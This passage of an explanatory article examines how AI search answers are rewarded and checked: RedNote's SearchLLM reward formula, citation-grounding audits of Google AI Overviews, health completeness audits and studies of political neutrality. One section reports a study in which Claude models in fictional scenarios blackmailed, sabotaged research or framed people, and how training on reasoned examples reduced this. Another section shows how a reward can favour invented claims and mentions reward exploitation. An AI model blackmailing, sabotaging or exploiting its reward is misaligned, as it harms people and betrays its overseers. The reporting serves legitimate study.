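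A rubric for the parent's question might have four items: the answer says that a separate cot is safest (weight 3), lists the conditions that make bed-sharing dangerous (3), warns about sofas (2) and stays under 150 words (2). A short answer that omits only the sofa warning and a complete answer of 170 words would both score 8 out of 10. Training on this rubric would therefore not favor the answer with the warning, although the rubric's author would probably prefer it.

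A rubric shows where an answer lost points, which a single overall score doesn't. But adding up the item scores lets a model make up for a failure on one item by doing well on another, and some items, such as brevity, are much easier to satisfy than others, such as accuracy. As a result, the easy scores rise while the hard ones fall, which engineers call a "seesaw effect".

### SearchLLM's twenty criteria

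In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to prevent this. They used it to train SearchLLM, which writes the AI search answers on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. SearchLLM first plans what the user needs to know. It then selects evidence from RedNote posts, the web and live data, and uses it to write an answer.

The reward has two layers. Hard constraints cover faults that make an answer unusable, and softer objectives cover how helpful it is.

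| Layer | Group | What the criteria check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard constraints | Hallucination (4) | No invented claims, in the first sentence or later; facts agree with outside knowledge; the model declines to answer when it has no evidence |
| Hard constraints | Basic quality (3) | No contradictions, gibberish or heavy repetition between replies |
| Hard constraints | Format (2) | Layout and length |
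| Softer objectives | Query (2) | The answer addresses the question asked; the plan is sound |
| Softer objectives | Evidence (5) | Sources are useful, relevant, varied and consistent, and cover secondary needs |
| Softer objectives | Richness (1) | The answer makes a variety of claims |
| Softer objectives | Usability (3) | The main point comes first; little is off-topic or repeated |

Simple programmed rules check layout and length. Model judges, all running on the language model DeepSeek-R1, score the other 18 criteria.

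To keep the judges consistent with human opinion, Wu and colleagues had two groups of experts score answers. The blind group saw only the query and the answer, much as a user would. The assisted group also saw the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited. This can help annotators catch plausible false statements that the blind group might miss, but it may also lead them to trust the judge's reasoning too readily. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided the case and clarified the standard.

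This works well for finding errors that only one group notices, but less well for omissions. If an answer about bed-sharing doesn't mention sofas, and neither does the judge's reasoning, both groups may give it full marks, and then the senior experts never see it.

### How much a broken constraint costs

The reward for an answer is

R = B × U.

U is the weighted mean of the scores on the softer objectives, with weights set by experts. B combines the scores on the hard constraints, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, each between 0 and 1:

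B = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (sₘ + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m).

This is a geometric mean, which multiplies *m* numbers and takes the *m*th root. The small number δ, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.01, smooths it. If an answer meets every constraint, each factor is 1 and so is B. If it fails one completely, the factor for that constraint is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

Without δ, one complete failure would make B zero, and no amount of helpfulness could raise the reward. But the computer calculates B using logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Near zero, tiny changes in a score would also cause huge changes in training. And if the reward were zero, an answer that broke one constraint would score the same as one that broke all of them, so the model couldn't learn that the first was better.

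The cost of a complete failure depends on how many constraints there are, because of the root.

| Number of constraints | B after one complete failure | Reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 21% |

Wu and colleagues list nine constraints that they call "non-negotiable". If all nine enter the formula separately, which is the natural reading, breaking one cuts the reward by 40 per cent. An answer that contains an invented claim but scores 0.9 on the softer objectives then gets 0.54, while a clumsy answer that breaks no constraint and scores 0.5 gets 0.50, so training would favour the answer with the invented claim. If the formula used one score for each of the three groups of constraints, that answer would get only 0.19.

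Even with nine constraints, the formula is much stricter than adding up the scores. U can't exceed 1, so an answer that completely fails one constraint can't get more than 0.60. Any answer that breaks no constraint and scores above 0.60 on the softer objectives gets a higher reward. If half the reward came from the average of the nine constraints and half from U, a complete failure on one constraint would lower the reward by only 0.056, and scoring 0.11 higher on U would make up for it.

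The penalty for breaking one constraint also shrinks as the list grows. If RedNote added eleven hard constraints to its current nine, on topics such as infant sleep and medicines, the penalty for inventing a claim would drop from 40 to 21 per cent. Leaving out the root would keep it at 99 per cent however long the list was, but small shortfalls would then add up, so an answer that scored 0.9 on each of the current nine constraints would lose about 61 per cent of its reward. A developer who wants a few rules to be close to absolute could apply the full penalty to those and keep the root for the rest.

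Another limit comes from the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). SearchLLM writes 16 answers to each query, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A small penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

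GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers in a group. If all 16 answers fail the same constraint and meet the others, B is 0.60 for all of them and cancels out. GRPO then rewards the most helpful answer as strongly as if none had broken a rule. If RedNote had a constraint that answers on infant sleep must mention premature birth, it would have no effect on training for a query where none of the 16 answers did so. Developers would need another way to supply an example that meets the constraint.

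### Results at RedNote

Wu and colleagues first tested whether the reward agreed with experts on 2,800 pairs of answers. They measured this by AUC, the percentage of pairs in which the answer experts preferred got the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 50. The reward scored 86.5, compared with 72.1 for a method in which a model writes a separate rubric for each query and 70.9 for a model trained to reason about answers before grading them.

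That is a clear improvement, though the reward still differed from the experts on about one pair in seven. Agreement also varied between the constraints. The judges matched the experts' labels in 92 per cent of cases on whether claims were invented, but in only 78 per cent on whether an answer contradicted itself. The team had calibrated the judges on 40,000 examples labelled by RedNote's experts, so the test shows how well the judges learned the company's standard but gives little evidence of whether that standard is good.

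The team then compared SearchLLM with models trained in other ways, including one that used the same criteria but simply added up the weighted scores.

| Group of criteria | Before this training | Weighted sum | SearchLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
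| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

Wu and colleagues attribute SearchLLM's better results to the formula. They argue that the weighted sum let the model sacrifice hard constraints for helpfulness, and they report that this sometimes happened during training. But the final scores don't show such a sacrifice, because the model trained on the weighted sum improved on all three groups of constraints. SearchLLM's largest advantage over that model was in the use of evidence, a softer objective.

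All the scores in this table come from the same judges that supplied the training reward, so the circularity objection applies here too. A blind comparison on 1,000 queries is better evidence. Human experts preferred SearchLLM's answers more often than the other models' answers, but they too were applying the company's criteria, such as factual consistency, richness and conciseness.

RedNote ran an A/B test in which each version served 10 per cent of live traffic. SearchLLM increased "valid consumption" by 1.03 per cent and reduced repeat searches by 2.81 per cent compared with the model already in use. Both differences were statistically significant. SearchLLM also performed well on some subjects that the team had left out of training, which suggests that what it learned was not limited to specific topics.

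Valid consumption means a user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds, long enough to read about twenty words. A repeat search means the user immediately reworded the query, which the company takes as a sign of dissatisfaction. A parent who reads "Yes, many families do this" and goes to bed would count as a success on both measures, while one who learns that premature babies are at greater risk and searches for more about it might count as a failure. These measures are reasonable for finding a song or a restaurant, but they measure user benefit only indirectly and can be misleading, as OpenAI found when its A/B test favoured a flattering version of GPT-4o.

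RedNote also has human auditors check a sample of answers every day for severe faults, including safety risks. Wu and colleagues report that the fault rate stayed minimal. This check is more relevant to social norms than reading time is, but it catches only the faults that auditors recognise.

### Who writes the criteria and what they leave out

RedNote's experts set the weights and settle disputes about the standard. Users have less direct influence. The training queries include some that led to complaints, so the model is trained more on those kinds of queries, but the experts' criteria determine which answers it learns to give.

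Wu and colleagues say the nine hard constraints protect safety, but none is specifically about it. Their example of a safety guarantee is a question about bumps on a succulent's leaves. The older model blamed bacteria and recommended an antibiotic, while SearchLLM correctly identified a fungal disease and recommended a fungicide. The older model made a factual error with practical consequences, which the constraints on hallucination are suited to catching. They are less suited to catching an answer that is accurate but omits a vital warning. For example, an answer to the parent could meet all nine constraints without mentioning smoking, alcohol or sofas.

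None of the 20 criteria specifically covers fairness, privacy, the user's age or harm to someone other than the user. RedNote may handle some of these with separate filters. But a filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't train the model to favor whichever remaining answer best protects the baby.

Some criteria could even discourage warnings. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked which gate to use for part of the Changbai Mountain scenic area. The older model named the wrong one, and added that the road has 18 bends and that travellers should bring medicine for motion sickness. Wu and colleagues count this advice as irrelevant detail, which is fair for someone who only wants to find a gate. But the parent didn't ask for a warning about sofas either, so a judge that had learned to penalise unrequested advice might mark down an answer that included one.

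The rule to put the main point first has a similar weakness. It suits questions with one answer, but British advice on bed-sharing depends on the baby's birth weight and who is in the bed. Google tells its raters that completeness may be critical on health topics where a short answer could mislead. RedNote's judges and Google's raters might therefore rank the same two answers to the parent in opposite orders, although both standards ask for accuracy and usefulness.

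Outside organisations write standards too. In *Google Search*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed Google's AI answers against its own eight principles and judged the answers "not safe enough to be kids' default answer machine". Its 2026 survey found that 75 per cent of American teenagers and pre-teens use AI answers in search results, so a standard designed for adults does not account for many of the people who read them. But an outside standard affects a model's training only if the company decides to use it.

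### Whether training on principles carries over

No checklist can cover every query. A rule about babies sleeping in bed doesn't mention car seats, where a parent may also leave a baby asleep. Developers therefore want a model to learn the reason for a rule and apply it to cases the rule leaves out.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something similar at Anthropic, though not in search. They put Claude models in fictional situations where the models could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases.

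The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI model behaving well in very similar situations. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by instructing the model to think about ethics and social norms, and deleted those instructions before training. The model in the new examples still behaved well, but more often explained why. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

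In one set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that more closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general.

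The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each response using the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as without any training.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations.

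These results are good evidence that a model can learn more from reasons than from correct behaviour alone, but it's an open question whether the same holds for search. A model might learn that the parent needs a warning because the person at risk can't speak up and the person asking may be too tired to look for bad news. It might then warn a parent about car seats even without a rule on them. But leaving out a warning is much less obviously wrong than blackmail, and a model that never blackmails anyone could still often leave out warnings.

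A later reward could also work against the principles. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, that later training was also meant to make the model harmless, so its reward was consistent with the principles. A search company that rewards brevity or reading time might train the model away from them. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution among the problems still to solve.

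Who writes the principles also matters more when a model applies them to new questions. A model that learned the American paediatricians' reasons for rejecting bed-sharing might apply the same caution to other questions about babies, while one that learned the British reasons might more often explain how to reduce a risk that parents are likely to take anyway. A mistaken principle could therefore affect more answers than a mistaken rule about bed-sharing, including answers on subjects its authors never considered.

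## Checking answers against their sources

A model that has learned good principles can still get its facts wrong, and a judge that sees only the answer may not notice. In AI search, the judge can check the answer against the pages that the service retrieves and usually cites. An answer is grounded if these pages support its claims. Developers can measure grounding without asking users anything, which is especially useful now that clicks are scarce and few people vote.

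### Grounding, truth and source quality

An answer can be grounded but false, for example if it tells the parent that sharing a bed with a baby is harmless and links to a blog post that makes the same false claim. It can also be true but ungrounded, as when it warns about sofas but links to a page about prams.

Source quality describes the cited page itself, regardless of how the answer uses it. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited pages on eight measures, including factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. An answer that cites a good page can still be ungrounded, because the model can misread the page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives an example from a test by the AI company Oumi. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse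 River instead of the Little River.

### From an answer to a score

To measure grounding, a checker first splits the answer into single claims, because a source may support only part of a sentence. "Bed-sharing is riskier if your baby was premature or you have been drinking" contains two claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the checker replaces words like "it" with what they refer to. The checker then compares each claim with the cited pages and grades it as supported, contradicted or, if the pages do neither, unsupported. People did this in early studies, but language models now do most of it.

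*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two scores. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they follow.

| Claim | Links | Links that support it | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate cot is the safest place for a baby | 1 | 1 | Supported |
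| Falling asleep with a baby on a sofa is dangerous | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| Bed-sharing is riskier for premature babies | 3 | 1 | Supported |
| Bed-sharing is safe if nobody in the bed smokes | 1 | 0 | Contradicted |
| Many parents share a bed without planning to | 0 | 0 | Unsupported |

Recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent, and precision is 3/6, or 50 per cent. Removing the two useless links about premature babies would raise precision to 75 per cent and leave recall unchanged.

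Neither score reflects how much a claim matters. The false reassurance about smoking lowers recall as much as the harmless remark about other parents does. A model could also raise its scores by writing less. An answer with only the first claim and its link would get 100 per cent on both measures, but it would no longer warn the parent about sofas or premature birth.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people assess four services (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). Citation recall averaged 51.5 per cent and citation precision 74.5 per cent. People tended to rate answers with more precise citations as less useful. The researchers think this is because some answers copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which makes citations precise but the text less helpful. A developer who rewarded both precision and users' approval might therefore have found that the two goals conflicted.

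### A check that needs no user

Users could check the sources themselves, but they seldom do. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people, mostly doctoral students and researchers, use Google and one of three AI search services (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). In 90-minute sessions, the participants asked technical questions from their own fields and then questions about public debates, such as why zoos should or shouldn't exist. They opened about one source per AI answer, compared with nearly four per Google search, partly because the AI answers cited only three sources on average.

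The participants opened the fewest sources when a debate question was worded to fit their own opinion, an average of 0.5 compared with 1.7 when it was worded against it. A parent who hopes to read "yes" is likewise probably less inclined to check a "yes" than a "no". The participants were experts who knew that researchers were watching, so ordinary users may well open even fewer sources.

All 21 participants complained of citations that didn't match the text. One recognised a statement as true but couldn't find it on the cited page. Eighteen complained that important claims had no citation at all. Venkit and colleagues grouped the complaints into 16 findings and derived 16 design recommendations from them, such as checking each attribution twice and declining to answer when the sources don't contain the information. In an earlier version of the paper, *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024),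 they linked the recommendations to eight automatic metrics and scored the three services. The scores largely matched the participants' complaints. Unsupported statements and inaccurate citations were common, and the services differed in how confident their answers sounded.

An automatic check can cover every answer, including the many that nobody rates, and can run before the user sees the text. It also gives more precise information than a thumbs-down because it identifies the unsupported claim, though it may not show whether retrieval missed the right page or the model failed to use it. Votes are a poor substitute because Search Arena's voters favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. The check requires only the answer and its source pages, so the company doesn't have to record what the user reads or does next.

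### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) applied this method on a large scale. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered them into Google from a fresh browser in Virginia. Of the 55,393 queries, 13.7 per cent produced an AI Overview.

Google showed an overview for 64.7 per cent of questions and 9.5 per cent of other queries. It showed one for 34 of the 35 questions that began with "can", so the parent's question would very probably get one. The rate was lower for politics (7.5 per cent) and for law and government (9.6 per cent) than for health (26.6 per cent). Google has said it limits overviews on sensitive topics, but it hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can only infer them from tests like this one.

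The researchers then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
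| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three grades as unsupported, which comes to 11.0 per cent before rounding. "Omitted" means the information is missing from the sources, not from the answer. One overview named a website that sold tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the overview's sources mentioned that website. One claim graded "incorrect" was that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but according to the cited page it would only loop around it.

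About 42 per cent of the overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7 per cent of them more than half of the claims were unsupported.

Two people regraded 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 11 per cent figure may still be too high, because the researchers didn't download videos or social media posts. If these had supported every claim they could have, the figure would drop to about 5.3 per cent. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers read them.

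Other features of the method make the overviews look better. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even one linked to a different sentence. The researchers also told the model to skip advice and instructions when it listed the claims, so "Don't fall asleep on the sofa with your baby" would not have counted. In the health category, 94.8 per cent of claims had support, but that figure leaves out much of what a parent would act on. It also comes from only 74 overviews, since trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment.

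### Why other tests give different figures

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found far less support for statements in health answers. The researchers entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, into Google in September 2026, and Overviews appeared for 96.4 per cent of them. HallOumi, Oumi's claim-checking model, found support for 47.1 per cent of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated that 56.7 per cent were supported, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 per cent. About a fifth of all statements made a factual claim with no citation.

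One unsupported statement was advice to a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Xu and colleagues' method would have skipped this sentence.

That difference probably explains part of the gap between 57 and 95 per cent. The two teams also used different questions and checking models. HealthBench's questions averaged 44 words, and the share of supported statements fell slightly as questions became more complex. Anyone who quotes a grounding score therefore needs to say what counted as a claim and which pages the checker read.

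Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined, and some made up links. Paid versions gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

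The Tow Center tested whether a tool could identify a source, which is a different skill from reporting what the source contains. Newer tests check whether the cited pages support the claims in an answer. Oumi tested AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. About nine in ten answers were correct, but according to Agnoli and colleagues, the checking model, HallOumi, found support for only 67 per cent of the statements. Google said that the study had "serious holes". The Decoder adds that HallOumi also makes mistakes, and that Google may answer the same question differently seconds later. Still, across the newer tests, a substantial minority of claims lacked support in the cited pages, even when the answer was right.

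### An answer faithful to a poor source

An answer can score 100 per cent for both recall and precision and still give a parent dangerous advice, for example by calling bed-sharing harmless and linking to a blog post that makes the same claim. This can happen even when the checker works correctly.

Similar cases occur in practice. An early AI Overview recommended eating rocks. Google's *AI Overviews* attributes this partly to trouble with satirical content. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches for images from misleading videos about wars, a plane crash and migrants in small boats. In four cases, the overview repeated false claims that people had shared with the videos on social media. If an overview linked to one of those posts, a grounding check would approve the overview.

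Studies disagree about how often AI search relies on poor sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than those in Google's ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with a finer measure of credibility. On its scale of 0 to 1, cited domains averaged 0.73, and domains on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.65. However, the advantage disappeared when they used a measure based on links between news sites. In the health audit, the overviews' sources scored slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. The overviews cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites.

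The result probably depends on which links AI Overviews are compared with, because the top five results are likely to be better than the rest of the first page. A parent who used to read only the first few links may therefore now get slightly worse sources, even if those cited in AI Overviews are better than the average link.

Nearly 30 per cent of the domains cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied did not appear on the first page of results, so users can't assume that an overview summarises the results below it. Those domains were slightly more credible than the other cited ones, so their absence from the first page isn't a sign of low quality.

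Source quality and claim support were almost unrelated in the same data (a correlation of 0.045, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A company therefore has to measure both, because switching to better sources would probably leave about as many unsupported claims, and answers without unsupported claims could still repeat bad pages.

Pages written by AI make source quality harder to judge. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They downloaded 19,154 of the cited pages and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, which flagged about 16 per cent of them. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

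The true share may be higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed about 31 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. AI-generated text isn't always unreliable, though, and some of the flagged pages came from the US government's archive of medical research papers. The researchers didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

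An AI search service can ground its answer in another model's mistake. If a language model writes a web page claiming that bed-sharing is safe for premature babies, the service can cite the page, and the checker will find that the answer matches its source. Several such pages would look like independent confirmation.

Grounding also can't settle disagreements between good sources, such as the one between American and British authorities over bed-sharing. An answer that follows either side could score 100 per cent, because the service chooses between the two sides when it selects sources, before it has made any claims to check.

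### An accurate answer without the warning

Now suppose the answer uses only excellent sources: "Many parents share a bed with their baby, and it can make night feeds easier. Keep pillows and blankets away from the baby." Every claim is true and has a supporting link, but the answer doesn't mention alcohol, smoking, sofas or premature birth. The checker can't detect these omissions because it examines only the claims in the answer.

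The health audit suggests that this kind of fault is common. HealthBench includes physician-written criteria for what a response to each question should contain and avoid. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against these criteria. The overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89 per cent of the lost points were for missing content rather than errors. The researchers also cite an earlier audit of questions about baby care and pregnancy, in which the vast majority of AI Overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

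The overviews did better in emergencies, where 94.9 per cent referred the user to care with appropriate urgency. But physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2 per cent of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim.

Grounding had almost no correlation (0.01) with the combined score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because the model writes mostly from what it learned in training and then finds links to match. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no version of the overviews written without retrieval.

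These results probably make the overviews look somewhat worse than they are. The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot responses, which have more room for detail than the shorter overviews. Errors by the checking model would also hide part of any real link between grounding and accuracy. The correlation was slightly higher for short questions, but even 0.06 is far too weak for a developer to treat a high grounding score as a sign of good medical advice.

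An answer can also misrepresent a source by using only part of it. Nineteen of the 21 participants in Venkit and colleagues' study complained that AI search selected information to fit the assumed slant of a question. One participant opened a cited page and found arguments for both sides, but the answer had used only one side's, so checking each claim separately would not have revealed the problem.

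A developer could run the check in reverse, by listing the claims in the cited page and checking which ones the answer left out. This would catch the missing line about premature babies if the answer cited the NHS page. But a web page may contain a hundred claims, and a short answer has to drop nearly all of them. Developers can't tell from the page alone which ones a parent must see, so someone has to decide that in a rubric. For HealthBench, physicians wrote a median of 12 criteria per question.

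## Neutrality and the range of views on contested questions

Physicians can write a checklist for an answer about a child's head injury because they mostly agree on what it should contain. No profession has that authority over a question like "Should immigration laws be reformed?" People usually ask for neutrality on such questions instead, and so do governments. In July 2025, the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. But "neutrality" covers at least four requirements, and an answer can meet one while violating another.

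### Four meanings of neutrality

An answer takes no stance if it doesn't tell the user which side is right. It balances its sources if it draws on the same number of pages from each side. It shows the range of reasonable views if it includes every position an informed person could hold. It shows views in proportion to their support if it gives the most popular view the most space.

The table applies these requirements to the immigration question and to the "chemtrails" theory that the trails behind aircraft come from a large-scale programme to change the weather or climate.

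| Requirement | "Should immigration laws be reformed?" | "Are chemtrails real?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stance | Sets out the arguments without choosing | Reports that some people believe it and others don't |
| Balanced sources | Five pages for stricter rules, five for looser ones | Five pages by believers, five by atmospheric scientists |
| Range of reasonable views | Also covers open borders, guest workers and leaving the law alone | Rejects the theory, because the evidence contradicts it |
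| Proportion to support | Depends on whether voters, legislators or economists count | Almost no space if scientists count, more if the public does |

The requirements conflict even on immigration. If 60 per cent of voters wanted stricter rules, 35 per cent wanted looser ones and 5 per cent wanted open borders, a 200-word answer that gave each view space in proportion to its support would spend ten words on open borders. An answer that balanced two sides might leave the idea out. One that covered the reasonable range would explain it properly, but supporters of stricter rules might complain that this made a fringe position look respectable. The service could also accurately report that most voters want stricter rules, but some users would read that as taking a side.

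An AI search answer that takes no stance on the chemtrail theory, or balances sources for and against it, makes a false claim look like an open question. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn against this "both-sidesism" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Showing only reasonable views avoids the problem, but someone must first judge the theory unreasonable, which is itself a stance. The idea of reasonable views comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

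Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a related argument by Rawls that nobody can achieve neutrality of procedure, aim and effect all at once. For example, Google could rank every party's pages by the same rules, without intending to help any of them, and its results might still win votes for one. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for degrees of neutrality, which requires someone to measure how neutral a system is.

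### Mentions of parties before two elections

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, attempted this for the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. In the week before each vote, they used automated browsers that typed and scrolled like people to query Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five EU countries and 15 American counties. The queries favoured no party and included "european parliament parties", "who should I vote for european elections 2024?" and "most important issues US elections 2024". The researchers also put longer questions, such as "What is the best European party?", to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and to ChatGPT, which couldn't. They collected 4,358 pages of search results and 205 written answers.

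They then counted the parties and politicians named in the results' headlines and web addresses, or in the text of the answers. For Europe, they sorted these into five groups from radical left to radical right. They compared each group's share of the mentions with its seats from the 2019 election, its projected seats in the polls and its share of news coverage. This tests for neutrality in the sense of mentioning each group in proportion to its support, with support defined in three ways.

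In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its 2019 result and 17 points above its share of news coverage. The other search engines showed the same pattern. In the United States, Google named the two main parties about equally often, but 83 per cent of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. The other search engines were more even.

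The language models came closer to the benchmarks. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more often than polls or past results would predict, but no more often than the news did. It gave the Greens more attention than most benchmarks would justify. On American issues, it matched voters' priorities more closely than Google did.

The European finding is fairly solid, since it holds for four search engines and three benchmarks. But its size nearly doubles from one benchmark to another, and choosing a benchmark means deciding what neutrality requires. In every country except Poland, news coverage already gave the radical right more attention than its electoral strength would suggest. A search engine that matched the news exactly would therefore be neutral by only one of the three benchmarks.

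A count of mentions also ignores tone. A headline that calls a party a threat to democracy counts as much as one that praises it. Damião and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research finding that visibility affected voting regardless of tone. That research is a good reason to measure visibility, but it doesn't show that Google's results were favourable to the parties they named.

The result for American issues is weaker. The researchers classed the economy as a Republican issue because Republican voters gave it more weight, although it matters to nearly everyone. Excluding the economy lowers Google's figure from 83 to 62 per cent. A page about immigration would also count towards the Republican side even if it argued for looser rules.

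The evidence on AI search is thin. Only Copilot searched the web, and the study's 205 answers are spread across two models, two elections and several languages. The study's dates are also inconsistent. Its table of settings dates the automated ChatGPT answers about the European election to June 2025, a year after the vote. The table also gives the model as GPT-3.5, while the main text gives it as GPT-4o. If the table is right, more than half of the answers about the European election were generated after the campaign.

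Most earlier studies found that language models lean left. Damião and colleagues think their own results differ because those studies asked models for opinions, while theirs counted which parties a model mentioned. Both findings could be true of the same model, which might mention right-wing parties often but describe them in terms their opponents would prefer.

### Debate questions that get a yes or a no

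In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for a stance in the text of the results. In December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to Google and compared the ordinary links, the AI Overview, and an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model with access to Google Search. One thousand of the queries were debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?"

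On these questions, 33.4 per cent of the overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 per cent of Gemini's answers. The systems took a side on whether to reform immigration laws, whether armies should include robots, whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis, and whether to restrict meat consumption to limit global warming.

The measure is simple, and it covers the sentence users are most likely to read. But it can count an uncontroversial statement as a stance. For example, people who want tougher enforcement and people who want more visas can both say "yes" to reforming immigration laws. It can also miss a stance, since an answer without a "yes" may still favour one side through its choice of arguments. Some of the overviews that opened with a verdict may also have given both sides further down.

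Both systems belong to Google and run on Gemini models, so the gap between 33.4 and 5.6 per cent is unlikely to reflect the company's politics. The format is a more likely cause, because an overview has to be short and direct. A rule that the main point should come first, like RedNote's, pushes a model towards a verdict even when the question has none.

The sources differed even more than the text. Grossman and colleagues measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. For debate questions, it averaged 0.24 between the overviews and the ordinary results, and 0.10 between the overviews and Gemini. When the researchers ran a sample of queries twice under identical conditions, the overlap between runs was only 0.66 for the overviews, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary results. So a user who finds an overview's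 sources balanced can't assume that the next user will see the same ones.

Publishers also influence which views are available. Gemini never cited 21 large publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and the *New York Times*, all of which block the use of their pages in its answers. If newspapers of one political leaning opted out more often, the cited sources would lean toward other views even if the ranking didn't change.

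The researchers also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. Overviews appeared for 93.8 per cent of these queries, far more often than Xu and colleagues found for trending political searches. Of the sources with a credibility rating, 10.6 per cent were rated medium or low for ordinary results, compared with 11.4 per cent for overviews and 15.0 per cent for Gemini. The difference between overviews and ordinary results is small, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

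### False claims as one side of a debate

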